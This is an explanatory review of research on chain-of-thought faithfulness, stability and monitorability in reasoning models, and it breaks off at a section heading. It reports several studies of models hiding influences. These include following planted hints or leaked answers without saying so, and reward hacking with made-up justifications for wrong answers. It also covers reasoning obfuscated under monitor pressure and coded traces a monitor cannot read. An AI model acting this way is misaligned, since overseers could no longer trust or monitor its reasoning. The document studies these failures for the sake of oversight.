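# Training Language Models for Stable and Faithful Reasoning Alongside Accuracy

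## What accuracy, stability and faithfulness mean, and how a model is trained for them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such models do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps first. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" is enough to elicit these steps. The text a model writes as reasoning before its final answer is called its chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Reasoning models don't need such a prompt because their developers train them to reason at length. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are well-known early examples.

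Most training for reasoning rewards only a correct final answer. This works well for accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. But people also read the reasoning, whether to find where a proof went wrong or to catch a model gaming its task, and they care whether it is steady (stability) and whether it reflects the computation that produced the answer (faithfulness). Some researchers have therefore proposed adding rewards and penalties for these properties to the training objective.

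The architecture of current models gives a reason to expect the text to matter. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result from the later layers can reach the earlier ones only through a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which works as a kind of scratch memory. Their argument applies to hard tasks, and a model may not need the text for two lines of school arithmetic. Even on hard tasks, the architecture does not guarantee that people can understand the information stored in the text.

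### The training loop

Reinforcement learning lets a model try a task, gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, which in some subjects a program can check without human help. For mathematics, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such programs, describes how they extract the final answer, put it into a standard form (so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal) and compare it with a reference. Code can be checked with a compiler and a set of test cases. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) gave to the last stage of its recipe for training open models.

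DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with a reward that had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning. Over the training run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural networks to grade the reasoning because it had observed that models learn to exploit such graders in large-scale training.

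The algorithm behind R1-Zero was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether a given score is better or worse than usual. GRPO drops that network and compares the model's answers with one another. For each question it samples a group of answers (16 for R1-Zero, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*), scores them all, and measures each score against the group. The result is the advantage of answer i:

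A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. For example, a school buys 15 boxes of 12 pens and gives 30 pens away. Asked how many pens are left, the model might produce these four answers.

| Trace | Written reasoning | Final answer | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
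| Complete | 15 × 12 = 180. 180 − 30 = 150. | 150 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Sparse | Take the pens given away from the total. | 150 | 1 | +0.58 |
| False | 15 × 12 = 170. 170 − 30 = 150. | 150 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Failed | 15 × 12 = 180. 180 − 30 = 160. | 160 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58 and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation would give +0.5 and −1.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

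GRPO then makes tokens more probable in answers with a positive advantage and less probable in those with a negative one. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, which is why *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) looks for ways to make the sampled answers more varied.

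The standard method gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whatever it contributed to the result, and *FIPO* (2026) criticises it for this. In the pens example, training makes the false statement 15 × 12 = 170 more likely. It also makes the true statement, 15 × 12 = 180, less likely on balance, because that statement occurs once in a rewarded answer, with an advantage of +0.58, and once in a penalised one, with −1.73. Over many groups such errors should average out, provided that true steps lead to right answers more often than false ones do. Still, right answers often contain wrong steps, and wrong answers often contain correct ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a study that split 1,000 solutions by the model Qwen3-8B into steps and judged each step separately. In the solutions with a right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong. In the solutions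 with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

### Why the outcome reward treats three traces alike

The complete trace has every step, every step is true, and 150 follows from them. The sparse trace omits the steps, so a reader cannot reach 150 from its one sentence, whether the model did the two calculations internally or recalled the answer. The sparse trace therefore lacks sufficiency, the property that another reader can reach the same answer from the written reasoning alone.

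The reasoning in the false trace is incorrect. It is probably also unfaithful, because 170 − 30 is 140, not 150. The model could have reached 150 from these steps only by making a second mistake that cancelled the first.

All three get a reward of 1, because the checker compares the number at the end with the reference and ignores everything before it. Better matching of numbers would not help, since the traces differ in the part the checker ignores. Real models produce such cases. *ContextRL* (2026) reproduces a physics problem about two pairs of magnets in which a model chose the right option after treating two facing south poles as attracting each other. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a correct answer from flawed steps is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. If the designer only wanted correct answers, the checker worked as intended.

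Even the complete trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* that accuracy training does not reward a model for making its answer depend on what it writes. The model may therefore write two true lines of arithmetic alongside an answer it had already reached without them.

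### Adding terms to the reward

The obvious remedy is to score something besides the answer. Most of the proposals share one general form:

R(x, y) = r_outcome(x, y) + λ_1 s_1(x, y) + … + λ_K s_K(x, y)

In this formula, x is the question and y is the whole response, including the trace. Each auxiliary term s_k is a score for some property of the response, and its weight λ_k sets how strongly it counts. A penalty is a term with a negative sign. Training maximises the average of the total R, and GRPO computes the advantage from R instead of r.

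An auxiliary term may score the whole trace or each step. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write an outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, whereas a step-level reward is given at the end of each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* also tests step-level rewards. It computes a token's advantage as the sum of the standardised rewards for the steps that end at or after that token, so different parts of one answer can get different signals.

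DeepSeek-R1 uses a modest auxiliary term. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese within one trace, so for R1 DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. Performance fell slightly, but DeepSeek-AI kept the reward because it made the traces more readable. This reward would not have penalized the false trace about the pens, because that trace stays in one language and its error is in the arithmetic.

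Suppose a scorer could recognise the complete trace, giving it 1 and the others 0, and this score had a weight of 0.2. The four totals would become 1.2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages would become +0.85, +0.43, +0.43 and −1.71. The complete trace would be reinforced twice as strongly as the other two right answers, and the wrong answer would still have the lowest advantage, which is roughly what a designer would want.

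When the outcomes tie, however, the size of the weight λ does not affect the advantages. If all four final answers are right and one trace earns the bonus, the totals are 1.2, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1.73 for the favoured trace and −0.58 for the rest. A weight of 0.02 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the shared outcome reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. If all four answers are wrong, the one with the best-scoring trace still gets +1.73. Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2026), whose method *StaRPO* adds stability rewards to GRPO, count it as a benefit that extra signals can separate answers with similar outcomes. This helps if the score measures what it should, but a small λ offers less protection against a flawed score than it seems to.

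### Three senses of stability

For Zhang and colleagues, stability means that each step within a single trace follows from the one before and the trace as a whole moves towards the answer. They illustrate three kinds of failure with a medical consultation. In semantic drift, the trace strays into the patient's travel history. In a logical leap, it goes from symptoms to advice without identifying the disease. In a repetition loop, it keeps repeating the same points. Part of the problem is that each response reads fluently and sounds confident.

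Stability can also mean consistency across repeated runs of the same model on the same question. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning strategy and task 30 times. In one head-to-head comparison, the better strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of runs, so a comparison based on one run of each had a fair chance of ranking them wrongly. The variation persisted at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token, so random sampling cannot be the main explanation.

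Finally, reasoning can be stable or unstable when the question changes in ways that should not matter. Replacing the school with a library, or pens with pencils, should not change the answer or the method. Potatmitis and colleagues distinguish this from what they measure, because a benchmark that perturbs the input tests sensitivity to the input, whereas theirs holds the input fixed.

A model can have one of these forms of stability without the others, and none of them guarantees a correct answer. A model that wrote the false trace about the pens every time, whether the problem mentioned a school or a library, would be perfectly stable across samples and under rewording, but it would still incorrectly calculate 15 × 12 as 170.

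### Short reasoning and compressed reasoning

The complete trace is short because the problem has two steps. In compressed reasoning, by contrast, the written trace omits or abbreviates steps that the model still carries out internally. The sparse trace is compressed if the model did both sums without writing them down.

The length of a trace is a poor guide to the difference. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write reasoning from an unrelated task before its answers. For example, it wrote a passage of calendar arithmetic before answering a question about binary strings. Such a trace has an ordinary length but contains none of the relevant steps. They use the term "internalised reasoning" for the general case in which a model uses the computation it does while writing the trace but does not express its reasoning in the words.

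Some compression is harmless. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. Compression becomes dangerous when it removes steps the reader cannot supply. Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important reasoning. A penalty that only counts tokens penalizes a step the reader needs as much as padding of the same length.

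### Faithfulness and the properties near it

Faithfulness is how closely a model's stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. Reading the reasoning cannot establish this, because the computation happens inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful step. The model's internal activations must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output.

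A trace's correctness is separate from its faithfulness. For example, a trace might multiply 15 by 12 to get 170, misread the number of pens given away as 20, and arrive at 150. If the model really made those two mistakes, the trace is faithful but wrong. If a model instead recalls an answer from memory and writes a flawless derivation beside it, the trace is correct but unfaithful.

Plausibility is how convincing a justification looks to a reader, and it guarantees neither of the other two. Li and colleagues asked a model to find security flaws in code. In one case, it claimed that null characters embedded in a string would cause a memory overflow. All three language models on a jury accepted this claim, although they were given the code and the reference answer. A human expert rejected it because the functions all stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen in the way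 the model described.

Legibility is whether a reader can understand the trace. Liu and colleagues trained another of their models to write its reasoning in a fixed code that replaced numerals and key words. Such reasoning can have high causal importance, meaning that cutting the text short or altering it changes the final answer a good deal, even though a reader without the codebook learns little from it.

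Monitorability is how well an observer who reads the reasoning can predict a property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. It depends on the observer as well as the text. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI explain that it can be lost because the relevant information is missing from the trace or because the monitor cannot make sense of it. They care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, because they consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure. Li and colleagues respond that evidence for either property does not establish the other. In one of their experiments, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint from a supposed authority had changed, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence either way about whether the traces were faithful.

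Monitoring is also less reliable if a model has high controllability, meaning it can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to, because it could leave out whatever the monitor looks for. Training can have a similar effect without any instruction. When a reward favours traces that look clean, signs of a behaviour may disappear from the reasoning while the behaviour continues, which is called obfuscation.

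## Whether stated reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer

Researchers cannot tell from a trace's text alone whether it is faithful. They test it by adding a hint to the question, cutting the reasoning short, or inserting a mistake into it, then checking how the answer and the text change. They also examine the model's activations while it writes. These tests measure different things, so a trace can pass one and fail another.

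### Planted hints

Suppose a model correctly answers 150 to the question about the pens. A researcher asks it again but adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is 160, and the model answers 160. The hint very probably caused the change. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the professor, it leaves out that cause.

Anthropic ran a much-repeated version of this test in April 2025, using a design from Turpin and colleagues (2023). It tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some hints gave the right answer and others a wrong one. A few were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata that contained an answer. Others were more worrying, including one that presented the answer as information the model had gained through unauthorized access to the system and left the model to decide whether to use it.

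After checking that the hints had affected the answers, Anthropic counted how often the reasoning mentioned them. Averaged across all hint types, Claude mentioned the hints 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access, the averages were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out a hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

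Anthropic had noticed that the models seldom used these traces to reach their answers. It thought that training on harder problems, where written reasoning is more useful, might make them rely on the text more and mention hints more often. It therefore gave an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet further outcome-based training on mathematics and coding. The disclosure rate at first rose by a relative 63% on one benchmark and 41% on another. Despite much more training, it then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and at 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

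In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, to test whether it would describe this reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task as intended) in its reasoning. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its reasoning traces. Often it wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks what increases cancer risk, a hint points to fish, and the model argues at length that fish is right. The reward depended only on the answer, so not mentioning the hint did not reduce it.

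Later tests found much higher disclosure rates. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models (anyone can download their parameters) on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer after giving a different one without the hint, which happened 10,276 times across five types of written hint. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. It classified 69.7% as doing so, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

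R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in Anthropic's 2025 study and 74.8% in Young's 2026 study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. One of the new hints instructed the model to use a leaked answer. Differences in set-up can apparently move a single model's rate by more than 35 percentage points, so the higher rate in 2026 doesn't show that models became more open.

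In Young's study, which used the same set-up throughout, disclosure varied a good deal with the type of hint. Traces acknowledged an answer from a leaked key 79.4% of the time, a claim about what the automatic grader expected 77.7% of the time, and the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a claim that the model itself had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation. Traces failed to mention social pressure more often than rule-breaking. Model size explained only about 7% of the variation in disclosure.

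Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. A cruder keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young compared each hinted run with a single run without the hint. Potamitis and colleagues found in *ReasonBENCH* that results vary between identical runs even at temperature zero, so some of the apparent effects of hints were probably chance, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose. Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One possible reason is that a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model mentions the conflict, while a helpful hint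 agrees with that working and goes unmentioned.

### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

A model could write a trace that mentions every influence on its answer and still not use that trace to produce the answer. Researchers test whether the model used the text by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes, which measures the text's causal importance. In the complete trace about the pens, researchers could delete the second line, 180 − 30 = 150, and make the model answer immediately. If it still answers 150, it did not need to write that line. They could also change 180 to 170 in the first line and let the model continue. An answer of 140 would suggest that the model relied on the number in the text, while an answer of 150 would suggest that it ignored or corrected the number.

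Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut traces short, added mistakes, paraphrased the wording, and replaced whole traces with filler. According to Young, they found that how much the text influenced Claude models' answers varied substantially from task to task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) lists the study among the evidence that traces may be less faithful in larger models. This would make sense if a larger model can do more of a given problem internally, since its answer would then be more likely to stay the same when the text is removed.

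More recent studies refine these interventions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) takes 50 correct answers for each model-dataset pair and either replaces the trace with an ellipsis or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. The experiments support its premise that models often reason post hoc on these tasks, settling on an answer before writing an argument for it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps in bracket-matching, logic and arithmetic problems while tracking the model's internal states. It locates a "reasoning horizon", the point in a trace where a step has the most causal influence.

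Both papers sample only problems the model got right, which sensibly avoids confusing unfaithful reasoning with failure at the task. But this excludes wrong answers, where a faithful trace is often most useful to a reader.

Models also make mistakes that no one inserted. The false trace about the pens, which contains the error 15 × 12 = 170, looks like what *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls silent error correction, in which a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning and corrects it only internally.

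*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that removing a step tests whether the model needs its chain of thought, while inserting an error tests whether incorrect text constrains what the model writes next. A model might need its chain of thought and still correct errors in it. If it corrects an inserted claim that 15 × 12 is 170, its answer stays the same, and a mistake-insertion test scores its reasoning as less important than that of a model that copies the error.

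*CRoS* (2026), in discussing such tests as training rewards, describes another problem, which is specific to truncation. Cutting a trace removes information along with reasoning. If the trace contains little useful information to begin with, the model is partly guessing, and its guess is likely to change wherever the trace is cut. Under the test, that change would count as evidence that the answer depends on the text.

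Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, used a gentler form of truncation. They cut a trace after some number of tokens and let the model carry on writing from there, 128 times. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates what they call the potential of the partial trace:

pot(c_<t; x) = P(y = y* | c_<t, x)

Here x is the question, c_<t is the trace up to token t, y is the model's final answer and y* is the correct answer. The potential should rise when a stretch of reasoning solves something the model finds difficult. Bachmann and colleagues prove that it rises on average across traces that end in a correct answer.

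Single traces were much more erratic. On 2024 AIME problems that a given model solved only some of the time, just 15% to 45% of its successful traces made fairly steady progress, depending on the model. Some went off on tangents that lowered the chance of success. In others, the potential stayed close to zero until the end and then jumped. Bachmann and colleagues associate these late jumps almost entirely with lucky guesses. The jumps occurred in 20% of successful traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model without special training for reasoning, and in none from Qwen3-32B, a larger model with such training.

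The same experiments contain good evidence that the written reasoning often helps produce the answer. In many traces the potential rose sharply when the model completed one conceptually difficult step, such as noticing that a problem was symmetric. A weaker model could also solve some problems that had previously been beyond it when given as little as 20% of a stronger model's trace, so the partial traces that helped must have contained some of the solution.

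If potential stays flat over a stretch of reasoning, that doesn't show that the model could have skipped that stretch. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that a model can do reliably but still has to do. When they cut the trace before the multiplication, the model writes it out again, whereas the earlier tests made the model answer without the reasoning that was cut.

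### Evidence from inside the model

All these tests treat the model as a closed box, whereas interpretability research tries to examine the computation directly. Arithmetic is a convenient case because the school method of adding the units, carrying, and adding the tens is well known. A model can correctly describe this method whether or not it used it. To check, researchers can trace which internal features contributed to the answer and map the connections in an attribution graph. For addition, Bachmann and colleagues cite findings that models' explanations do not match their internal computation.

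This happens most easily with short sums, because the model doesn't need the written reasoning to solve them. For longer reasoning, researchers can use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from a model's activations. If a probe can predict the answer before the model has written its reasoning, the reasoning may only justify a choice the model has already made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* is about decoding these early answers and steering them, which means altering the activations to push the model towards a different answer. Steering matters because information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. For this reason, Li and colleagues included both presence and causal effect in their definition of a faithful step.

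*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined when the answer forms in nine models on seven benchmarks. The models included pairs of Qwen2.5 and R1 models with the same architecture at three sizes. Models often reached an answer internally and then went on producing plausible reasoning, which was more common than outright contradiction between the text and the internal state. The paper describes related work that found the same pattern, especially on easier tasks. It also argues that a chain of thought can improve accuracy and still be a poor guide to when the model reached its answer.

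Early commitment to an answer does not by itself show that the stated reasoning is unfaithful. A model might work out 150 internally within a few tokens and then write the multiplication and subtraction it had just done, in which case the text would be accurate. The text would be unfaithful if the model had reached 150 some other way. A probe that reads only the answer cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

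A model's internal activations can also show what a trace leaves out. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave small models the hint about the Stanford professor and kept the traces that contained none of the hint's words. They then used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words from its vocabulary. Words related to the hint appeared among the five strongest candidates, often near the word "answer", after contrasting words such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The models were still representing the hint while writing text that didn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the logit lens gives only a coarse view and does not establish that these representations changed the answer.

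### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

The main dispute is over what a failed hint test means. Zaman and Srivastava argue that it shows the stated reasoning is incomplete, which people have mistaken for unfaithfulness. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. The stated reasoning may omit the hint and still list steps the model took.

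To test this, they gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, metadata containing an answer, and black squares marking an option. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the traces that followed a hint failed to mention it. They then ran other tests on these traces. When they replaced a trace with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. By that standard, a fair number of the traces that failed to mention the hint still affected the answer.

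The other check trains the model to forget one reasoning step, then has it answer with no chain of thought. A trace counts as faithful if forgetting at least one of its steps changes the answer. At least half of the eligible traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed. A trace is eligible only if the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, so the check can show that the content of a step matters to the model's computation, but not that the model needed to write the step down.

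Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into a part that goes through the written reasoning and a part that doesn't. Let x be the original question and x_h the question with the hint, and let c and c_h be the traces that the model writes for each. If p_h is the probability of the hinted answer, then averaging over questions gives

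direct effect = mean of [p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

indirect effect = mean of [p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

To measure the direct effect, one adds the professor hint to the question but keeps the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, one removes the hint but pastes in the reasoning the model wrote with it. For this hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. Which effect was larger depended on the model and the task. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which gives the answer outright, and the indirect effect for the black squares, which are subtler.

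This is good evidence that such traces have some effect on the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that these traces are often not purely post hoc. Statements tend to appear in a trace because they are useful, and mentioning the hint may not be. A persuasive case for answering 160 would move the model towards 160 whether or not it mentioned the hint that prompted it. The hint can therefore influence the answer through the text without being disclosed there.

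Zaman and Srivastava also sampled up to 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In this formula, n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c (here a count, not a trace) is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, the value for gemma-3-4b-it rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the reports were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

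That inference is doubtful. If each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it would be 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Yet nine in ten traces would still not mention it, and a reader usually gets only one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance would produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the curves for metadata and black squares stayed nearly flat in the small models. But a mention rate of 0.1% would also produce a nearly flat curve, reaching only 1.6% at k = 16.

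The two sides may want different things from a trace. Someone checking whether a model used a leaked answer key needs the trace to mention the key, even if the derivation is otherwise honest. Someone looking for the faulty step in a proof needs the written steps to be the ones that led to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests are useful for measuring whether a model discloses a known influence, but they object to calling the result faithfulness.

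### When the model needs to write the steps down

Anthropic noted that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model might have to write out its real reasoning. This is again the architectural argument of Korbak and colleagues that a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini models by making the hint hard to use. Dhoot (2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. A simple hint gives the answer directly, while a complex one requires a calculation, for example by numbering the letters from A = 0 and giving the answer as (X + D) mod 4. Since X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. A model can follow this hint only by doing the calculation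 somewhere.

Dhoot tested each model on 60 questions that it could answer correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. With simple hints, every model silently followed the hint more often than it would have picked that answer anyway. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. When models followed a complex hint, they generally wrote out the calculation.

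Dhoot points out that the result has more than one explanation. Models may have been unable to decode the hint without writing, or they may have been less inclined to follow a hint they had to decode. The judge also used different criteria, looking for an attribution to the hint when hints were simple and for the calculation when they were complex. Outsiders generally see only summaries of the reasoning of closed models such as GPT-5.5, and these may have left out some mentions that were in the full reasoning.

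Dhoot then measured how much each model needed its chain of thought to decode 15 kinds of hint (five families at three levels of difficulty), by subtracting its decoding accuracy when it had to answer immediately from its accuracy with written reasoning. This need depended on the model as much as on the task. Most models had to write out multiplications of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Nearly all could solve small elimination puzzles without written reasoning, but OLMo3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B could not.

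Concealment of the hint stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task, and it had little or no correlation with whether the model needed to write out its reasoning to decode the hint. This is encouraging for current models, but it weakens the argument that models disclose their reasoning because they need to write it out. A model that writes out a calculation it could have done silently does so out of habit, and Dhoot warns that training a model against a monitor could remove that habit.

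OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) indirectly supports the view that writing out more reasoning helps. Across 13 evaluations, models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model reasoning at length could roughly match the performance of a larger one reasoning briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation. This fits the idea that a larger model can do more reasoning without writing it down. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also brought out more information, mostly in the reasoning it wrote before replying.

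Anthropic's finding that disclosure was lower on harder questions does not contradict this, because a model can use an easy hint without writing anything, even when the question is hard. A hard question may even make the model more likely to use the hint, since the alternative is more work. Question difficulty is therefore separate from what matters here, which is whether the model can do the thing one wants to detect without writing it down. The task also has to be within the model's ability. The late jumps that Bachmann and colleagues found in small models came on very difficult problems, where the models guessed.

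Dhoot notes that even a model that has to write out its reasoning could write it in a form a monitor cannot decode, like the coded reasoning Liu and colleagues trained a model to produce.

### Why measures rank the same models differently

In a faithful trace, the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties that tests measure: sufficiency (the reasoning determines the answer), completeness (the reasoning captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer) and necessity (the model uses the reasoning, so altering it changes the answer). The paper measures them by blocking parts of the model's attention so that the model has to answer from the reasoning alone or from the prompt alone.

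A hint test mainly measures whether the stated reasoning is complete, and a truncation test mainly measures whether the answer depends on it, so a model can pass one and fail the other without either result being wrong. Suppose a prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer is 160. A model that reads the opinion, writes an argument for 160 without mentioning the professor, and depends on that argument for its answer fails the hint test but passes the truncation test. Another model writes that it is trusting the professor, but its answer is fixed as soon as it reads the hint, and it would have answered 160 without writing anything. That model passes the hint test and fails the truncation test.

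In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, gemma-3-4b-it did better when the test removed its reasoning trace from the context, replacing it with an ellipsis, and worse when the test changed the model's parameters to make it forget individual steps. Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern.

Even a single test can produce different rankings, depending on who reads the traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me*. One searched for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested, and found that 74.4% of traces acknowledged the hint. Another used the same patterns and sent everything they missed to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave the 69.7% reported above.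 The gap depended heavily on the type of hint:

| Hint | Cases | Patterns plus panel | Sonnet 4 | Accepted only by patterns plus panel | Accepted only by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Automatic grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
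| Leaked answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

When the hint is the professor's opinion, the classifiers disagree almost entirely on traces that mention him in passing. A trace might note his view, work through the problem at length, and end up agreeing with him. A pattern search counts this as disclosure, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on his view may not. For the grader hint, the classifiers disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 cases (19%), even though their overall rates differ by only 2.9 points. Young did not check either classifier against human labels, so there is no way to tell which was more accurate.

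The choice of classifier changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young therefore recommends reporting a range of results from several classifiers, and warns against comparing rates from studies that used different ones.

Which model appears to conceal more also depends on whether the rate is computed over all hints or only those the model followed. Suppose one model follows 40% of hints and hides a quarter of those, while another follows 10% and hides four fifths. The first silently follows 10% of all hints and the second 8%, so the first looks worse by that measure, but the second conceals a much larger share of the hints it follows. In real models, Dhoot found that Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle of the range for concealment,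 while GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and concealed the most. Disclosure rates also exclude questions on which the hint had no effect, so each model's rate is based on a different set of questions. In Young's data, the rate covered 554 cases for MiniMax-M2.5 and 1,308 for Qwen3.5-27B.

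## What rewarding only the right answer does to reasoning

Researchers usually run tests with hints, truncation and inserted mistakes on a finished model. Running them before and after training can show how the outcome reward itself changes reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this on 40 tasks in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, an ICML paper. They trained small models using GRPO with a reward for correct answers, then checked whether the answers depended more on the written reasoning than before and whether that reasoning had become easier to follow.

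### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

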